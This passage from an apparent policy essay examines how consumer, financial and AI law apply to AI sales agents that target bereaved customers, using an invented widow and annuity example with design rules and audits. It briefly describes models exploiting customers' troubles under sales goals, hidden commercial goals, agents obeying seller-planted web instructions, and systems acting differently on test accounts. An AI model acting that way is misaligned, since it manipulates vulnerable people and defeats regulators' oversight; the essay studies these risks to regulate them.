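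Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view. According to its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. CXM's *UK Regulator Reminds Businesses* quotes the CMA as saying that effects on consumers' decisions matter most, "not the novelty of the technology".

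The comparison with an employee works well for what an agent writes. If it reminds the widow that she is on her own now, the bank can't avoid responsibility by saying that no member of staff chose those words. The comparison is weaker on knowledge, which matters because the UCPD's misfortune factor requires the trader to be aware of the misfortune. When a salesman rings a widow because he has read the death notices, a court can usually treat his knowledge as his employer's. An optimiser that responds to late-night logins has no comparable knowledge. Courts could treat the operator as knowing whatever its system relied on. If a payment to a funeral director raised the widow's score, the bank would then count as aware that her husband had probably died.

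Making the developer pay for a bad sale is harder. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money lost on an unsuitable annuity. Still, developers can do a lot to prevent exploitation. When Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models the same sales goals, most used customers' troubles to promote those goals, while one hardly promoted them at all. A bank that buys a model can't easily change this behavior, and the developer can't know that the bank will use the model to sell to someone in the week of a funeral. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for how the model behaves under ordinary sales instructions, and the operator responsible for the goal, the data and the timing.

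The widow's own agent complicates this. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, reports that the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems. The case concerned an anti-hacking law, but the Digital Fairness Act starts from a similar premise, that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for her.

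That premise would be harsh if it made her bear the loss whenever a seller tricked her agent. Her agent isn't grieving, so the date of message B doesn't exploit a weakness in it, but it may have other weaknesses, such as obeying instructions that a seller has hidden in a web page. The tests in consumer law depend on how a consumer would react, so they fit this situation badly. The simplest solution is to treat a seller who deceives her agent as having deceived her. If the agent was defective, she may also have a claim against its provider. The European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* discusses faulty digital assistants under the rules on products that don't conform to the contract.

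### The Digital Fairness Act's rules for agents

Article 3 of the DFA defines an automated system as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Software still counts even if the user approves every purchase. The law firm Bristows, cited by Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the definition may even cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

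Article 26 would apply to traders that offer such systems to consumers, including shops with their own assistants. The first time a consumer used one, she would have to choose how much it could do alone:

- ask her to confirm every contract
- ask her to confirm only some contracts, using criteria she sets, such as a maximum price
- conclude contracts without asking her

The consumer could change her choice at any time, and the trader would have to give her a lasting record of it. Before asking her to confirm a contract, the agent would have to tell her the price and who the seller is. Legal 500 adds that, according to the proposal's recitals, she keeps her consumer rights even if she lets the agent act entirely on its own.

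The strictest provision applies when the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and ask the user to confirm, whatever setting she chose. If the widow's agent found her a €3,000 headstone and earned a commission from the stonemason, it would have to mention the commission and wait for her answer. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the European Commission drew on, considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal. Dolejš explains that the disclosure is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents". How the provision applies to a shop's own assistant is less clear, since the shop profits from every contract the assistant proposes.

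In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch says the rules should keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Control works well against hidden commissions, but it helps less when the consumer's own judgment is impaired, because the agent returns the decision to, for example, a woman who hasn't slept. Her earlier choices can also cause problems. If she told her agent last year to reorder household supplies without asking, it may keep buying her husband's razor blades when he no longer needs them.

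These rules would do almost nothing about the bank's messages. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not cover the annuity. Even for other products, it covers agents that buy for a consumer, not agents that persuade her to buy something herself. Coverage matters because any breach of the DFA's new digital chapter would automatically be unfair, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. A regulator could act against an undisclosed commission without proving that it changed anyone's decision, but under the general clause it would still have to prove that message B was likely to distort decisions.

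Article 27 would reduce the information a seller must provide when software acts for both sides. That seems sensible, although the widow may later want to read what her agent agreed to. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the DFA would fully bind traders by 2030 at the latest.

### What British regulators expect

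British regulators are applying existing law to AI agents. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before use, monitor them afterwards and fix problems quickly, especially if an agent deals with vulnerable customers or large numbers of people. Businesses should also tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. For marketing campaigns, the CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review what the agent produces and check that offers are genuine.

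Such a reviewer would probably stop message C but let message B through, unless they could also see the rule that chose the recipients and the day. The CMA also suggests A/B testing, in which a business compares two versions on different customers. A bank with a sales optimiser already does this constantly to find out what sells. The same tests would reveal harm only if the bank also recorded cancellations, complaints and the time since a death. The CMA published a research paper alongside the guidance, and the law firm Cripps, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), interprets the two publications as a sign that enforcement will increase.

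The widow's bank would also answer to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank could argue that grief doesn't count as a vulnerability under the AI Act, but a British bank would struggle to argue this to the FCA, whose 2021 guidance lists bereavement among the life events that can make a customer vulnerable. In November 2026 the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and gave examples of good and poor practice.

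The CMA, the FCA and the regulators for privacy and communications work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to personal agents, which work for consumers. In a joint letter to ministers, published in November (DRCF, 2026), the regulators set out what they expect of firms that launch such agents.

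### Six design rules and what they cost

Engineers can keep an agent well within the legal limits by giving it rules more specific than "don't exert undue influence," which they can't build into it.

**Firms should use signs of distress to help customers, not to sell to them.** The misfortune factor and the fairness principle in data protection law both support this. The bank would split its system into a service side and a sales side. The service side would have access to the payment to the funeral director and could send message A, about the survivor's pension. The sales side would receive only a temporary hold on contacting the customer. The optimiser might still learn that people buy readily just after a hold ends, so the bank would have to keep past holds out of the sales data.

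The rule prevents the bank from tailoring good offers as well as bad ones, but it makes detection errors much less harmful. In this hypothetical example, the bank's detector wrongly flags about 1,000 customers a fortnight. Sending them condolences would be grotesque. Leaving them alone would delay five sales, assuming one in 200 would have bought something that month.

**AI agents should pause sales contact after a grave event.** The American waiting periods for lawyers are the model, and software can improve on them by varying when each customer's pause ends. If the bank chose a random end date between the 30th and 180th day after the death, its agent couldn't send offers to all bereaved customers on the 31st. Some widows would wait months for an offer they would have liked sooner, although the agent could answer at once if they asked.

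**An agent should give the real reason its message came now.** This rule addresses the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A language model asked to explain a date that an optimiser chose will produce a plausible reason, whether or not it is true, so the explanation should come from the log of what raised the customer's score. For a widow, it might read, "We are writing because recent payments suggest a change in your household." This is awkward even if the bank is right, and it would alarm a customer whose household hadn't changed. Disclosure also may not protect the widow. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites research in which disclosure backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

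**The agent should set no deadlines during that period.** The Court of Justice in Orange Polska and the California court in Odorizzi both treated warnings about delay as a sign of pressure. The rule should cover only deadlines that the seller controls, because the widow still needs to know if a pension claim has a closing date. Annuity rates move with interest rates, so a bank that kept its quote open for a month would take on some risk and probably charge all its customers slightly more.

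**Operators should register their agents' commercial goals.** Jiang and colleagues found that hidden goals are hard to detect from a conversation, so a regulator needs the operator's instructions. The register would list the products the agent promotes, any commissions and, most importantly, what the system is rewarded for. Otherwise, an operator could truthfully register the instruction "help customers plan for the future" while an optimiser chose recipients and wording purely to increase sales. Companies will object that their instructions are trade secrets, but they could file them confidentially. Small firms that rent a ready-made agent may not know how it learns. If they don't, the supplier should have to tell them.

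**Let a human take over.** A person should step in when a customer mentions a death and before she commits herself to something hard to undo. This costs less than one might expect. In the invented experiment, 40 of every 1,000 widows bought the annuity on the eighth day, and the bank has about 13,000 newly widowed customers a year:

13,000 × 40/1,000 = 520 buyers

Talking with each buyer for an hour would take about a third of one employee's year. But if that employee earned commission, the widow might have been better off with the agent.

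### How a regulator could check

| Design rule | Test |
|---|---|
| Distress signals don't drive sales | Open pairs of test accounts that differ only in a funeral payment, and compare the sales messages they receive |
| Sales pause after a grave event | Compare the dates of sales messages with dates of death |
| The message gives the real reason for its timing | Compare the stated reason with the log of inputs behind the chosen date |
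| No deadlines | Have test customers ask what happens if they wait |
| Registered goals | Compare the register with the agent's instructions and with what the optimiser rewards |
| A human takes over | Have test customers mention a death, and time how long a person takes to reply |

The paired-account test applies Jiang and colleagues' method to a working system, changing one fact and comparing the results. Suppose a regulator runs 500 pairs for two weeks, and 60 of the accounts with a funeral payment receive an annuity offer, compared with 20 of those without one. The payment, or something the system infers from it, would be prompting the extra offers. The bank couldn't attribute the difference to bereaved customers being older or richer, because the accounts in each pair would be otherwise identical.

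Test accounts may not show how a system treats real customers, however. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. A sales system might likewise treat test accounts differently, even if nobody planned it, so the regulator would also need logs from real customers.

### A randomised-delay audit

These tests show whether an operator follows the rules, but not whether early contact harms customers. For that, a regulator could order a randomised-delay audit. The bank would assign recently widowed customers at random to receive the same annuity offer either at once or 30 days later. Suppose that 5% of those contacted at once buy and 40% of these buyers cancel. Of those contacted later, 2% buy and 10% of the buyers cancel. If a kept purchase counts as an unregretted one, the shares of customers who make one are:

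At once: 5% × (1 − 0.40) = 3.0%

After 30 days: 2% × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8%

| Per 10,000 customers | Contacted at once | Contacted after 30 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Cancel | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Keep the annuity | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The bank will correctly point out that early contact left 120 more women with an annuity they chose to keep (last row). A critic will point out, also correctly, that 180 of the 300 extra sales, or 60%, ended in cancellation (the row above).

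Early contact produces one and a half extra cancelled purchases for every extra purchase that lasts, so it does more good than harm only if keeping an annuity helps a widow more than one and a half times as much as cancelling one hurts her. That is easily true if she can cancel with one click and get a full refund, but it may not be if cancelling takes three phone calls and a fee in the month after a funeral.

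The figure of 3.0% also assumes that everyone who kept the annuity was glad of it. Some will have missed the cancellation period, which ran while they were still in mourning. If 40% of the 300 early buyers who kept it regret doing so and none of the later ones do, the advantage disappears:

300 × (1 − 0.40) = 180

The most useful further information would therefore come from asking buyers, the same length of time after each purchase, whether they would buy the annuity again. If 10% of those who kept it after early contact and 5% of those who kept it after later contact said no, early contact would still have produced more satisfied buyers, 270 compared with 171. If the shares were 45% and 5%, it would have produced slightly fewer, 165 compared with 171.

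The bank should also find out what the other customers did. Women who turned down the later offer may already have bought a better annuity elsewhere, or may have spent a lump sum they later needed as income. A third group that received no offer would show how many would have bought anyway. If widows in the first group were much worse at choosing the better of two quotes, the regulator would have evidence of impaired judgment that doesn't depend on cancellations.

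The audit requires the bank to send some widows the message that a pause would forbid. A regulator could allow this once, with customers who had agreed in advance to take part. After that, the random end dates of the pauses would keep producing similar data, at least for the period after the 30th day, without anyone receiving a sales message sooner than the rule allows.

### Warnings during a conversation

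Another approach is to help the customer notice pressure as it happens. DISARM, a chat interface built by Kynnedy Smith and colleagues, interrupts early in the conversation with a warning the user has to see. It then labels replies that contain manipulative tactics, such as flattery or scarcity, as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open a label to see the wording highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what hidden incentive it might serve. A summary tracks the tactics across the conversation.

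The researchers first tried a prototype on 12 people. One said the labels made it clearer that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers removed a side panel that listed every tactic found so far, because hardly anyone used it and people found the amount of information overwhelming. A tired widow might have the same difficulty.

In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who had DISARM shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who didn't. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable. The effect looks much larger than in the ebook experiment described earlier, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference. Explaining a tactic may work better than labelling a product, though the DISARM experiment measured beliefs and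 the ebook experiment measured choices.

The DISARM experiment can't show how often such warnings would put people off honest advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A tool that looks for manipulative wording would also find little to flag in message B. The widow's own agent could do better, because it may know when her husband died. It could tell her that the bank wrote eight days after his death and that the annuity will still be on sale in the spring, or it could hold the message until she wants to think about money.

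### Developers' own rules

AI developers have also written rules about manipulation, which apply to operators through contracts and to models through training. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is the most specific about sales. Operators may restrict what its model Claude does for users but may not turn it against them, and Claude should not manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting emotions. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is close to the disclosure test from the second section and, like that test, works poorly on shameless sellers.

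The rule against exploiting emotions should prohibit the remark in message C about the widow being alone. The 48-hour deadline is real, so citing it isn't false urgency, though Claude might still decline to press it on someone in mourning.

OpenAI covers this subject in several documents. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own or try to increase OpenAI's revenue. This does little to address a bank that uses the model to increase the bank's own revenue. The company's October 2025 usage policies are more relevant because they forbid customers from using its services to exploit people's vulnerabilities. Its January 2026 advertising principles promise that ads will be labelled and will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but not that ads will avoid moments when users are vulnerable.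 OpenAI has since relaxed its limits on health and finance ads.

Google DeepMind's rule is for much larger dangers than the sale of a few hundred extra annuities. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

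Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal. A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For a sales agent, that would mean losing a sale during a pause rather than rewording an annuity offer as a service message. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

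None of these rules handles timing well. The program that picks the eighth day may be an ordinary statistical model that no AI developer supplied. It then prompts a language model to write a friendly letter about annuities, and nothing in that request is grounds for refusal. Mentioning the death in the prompt would provide grounds to object, but a worse model could exploit that information. A bank that dislikes one developer's rules can also switch to another developer or run an open model on its own computers, so these policies can't replace the law.

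### Detection, lost offers and proxies

CCIA objects on privacy grounds that companies would have to detect vulnerable people in order to protect them. This objection is weak against these design rules, because they mostly restrict inferences that companies already make. A seller that makes no such inferences could have every customer wait two weeks between the quote and the contract for purchases that are hard to undo. This would inconvenience many people who don't need protecting, but the seller wouldn't have to know anything about their private lives. The widow's personal agent could also tell sellers "no sales messages until June" without revealing that anybody had died.

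A more serious worry is that customers will miss useful offers if banks are too cautious. In the invented audit, 120 more customers in every 10,000 kept an annuity when the bank wrote at once, and some of them may have badly needed the income. The problem is worse for someone who has just lost his job. If his bank has to wait 30 days before offering to refinance his debts, he may borrow from a payday lender that reached him through a search advertisement and observes no pause. It would be better to apply the pause only to products that customers could buy later just as well. For urgent needs, the agent could still write to him about his options, including free debt advice and products the bank doesn't sell, if the bank earned nothing from his choice.

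The hardest problem to solve is that an agent can learn proxies for distress. If the bank deletes the funeral payment from its sales data, the optimiser may use the silent card instead, and if the bank deletes that too, late-night logins may do almost as well. Deleting variables one at a time won't work when so many of them carry the same information. The bank has to look at whom the system contacts:

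contact ratio = P(sales message | recently widowed) ÷ P(sales message | similar customer, not widowed)

The bank can calculate this without inferring anything new. Most families eventually report a death, and the bank can then check what its system sent the surviving spouse before the report. If 12% of recent widows received an annuity offer in those weeks, compared with 4% of similar customers, the ratio is 3, and the system is singling out widows, even if nobody gave it a category for bereavement. The bank could then penalise the optimiser for such contacts and measure the ratio again.

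A ratio of 1 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the system might send widows no more offers than other people but still send those offers on the nights they feel worst. The method also works only for events the bank eventually learns about, such as a death the family reports or a job loss that stops salary payments. It would miss loneliness, which nobody reports to a bank.
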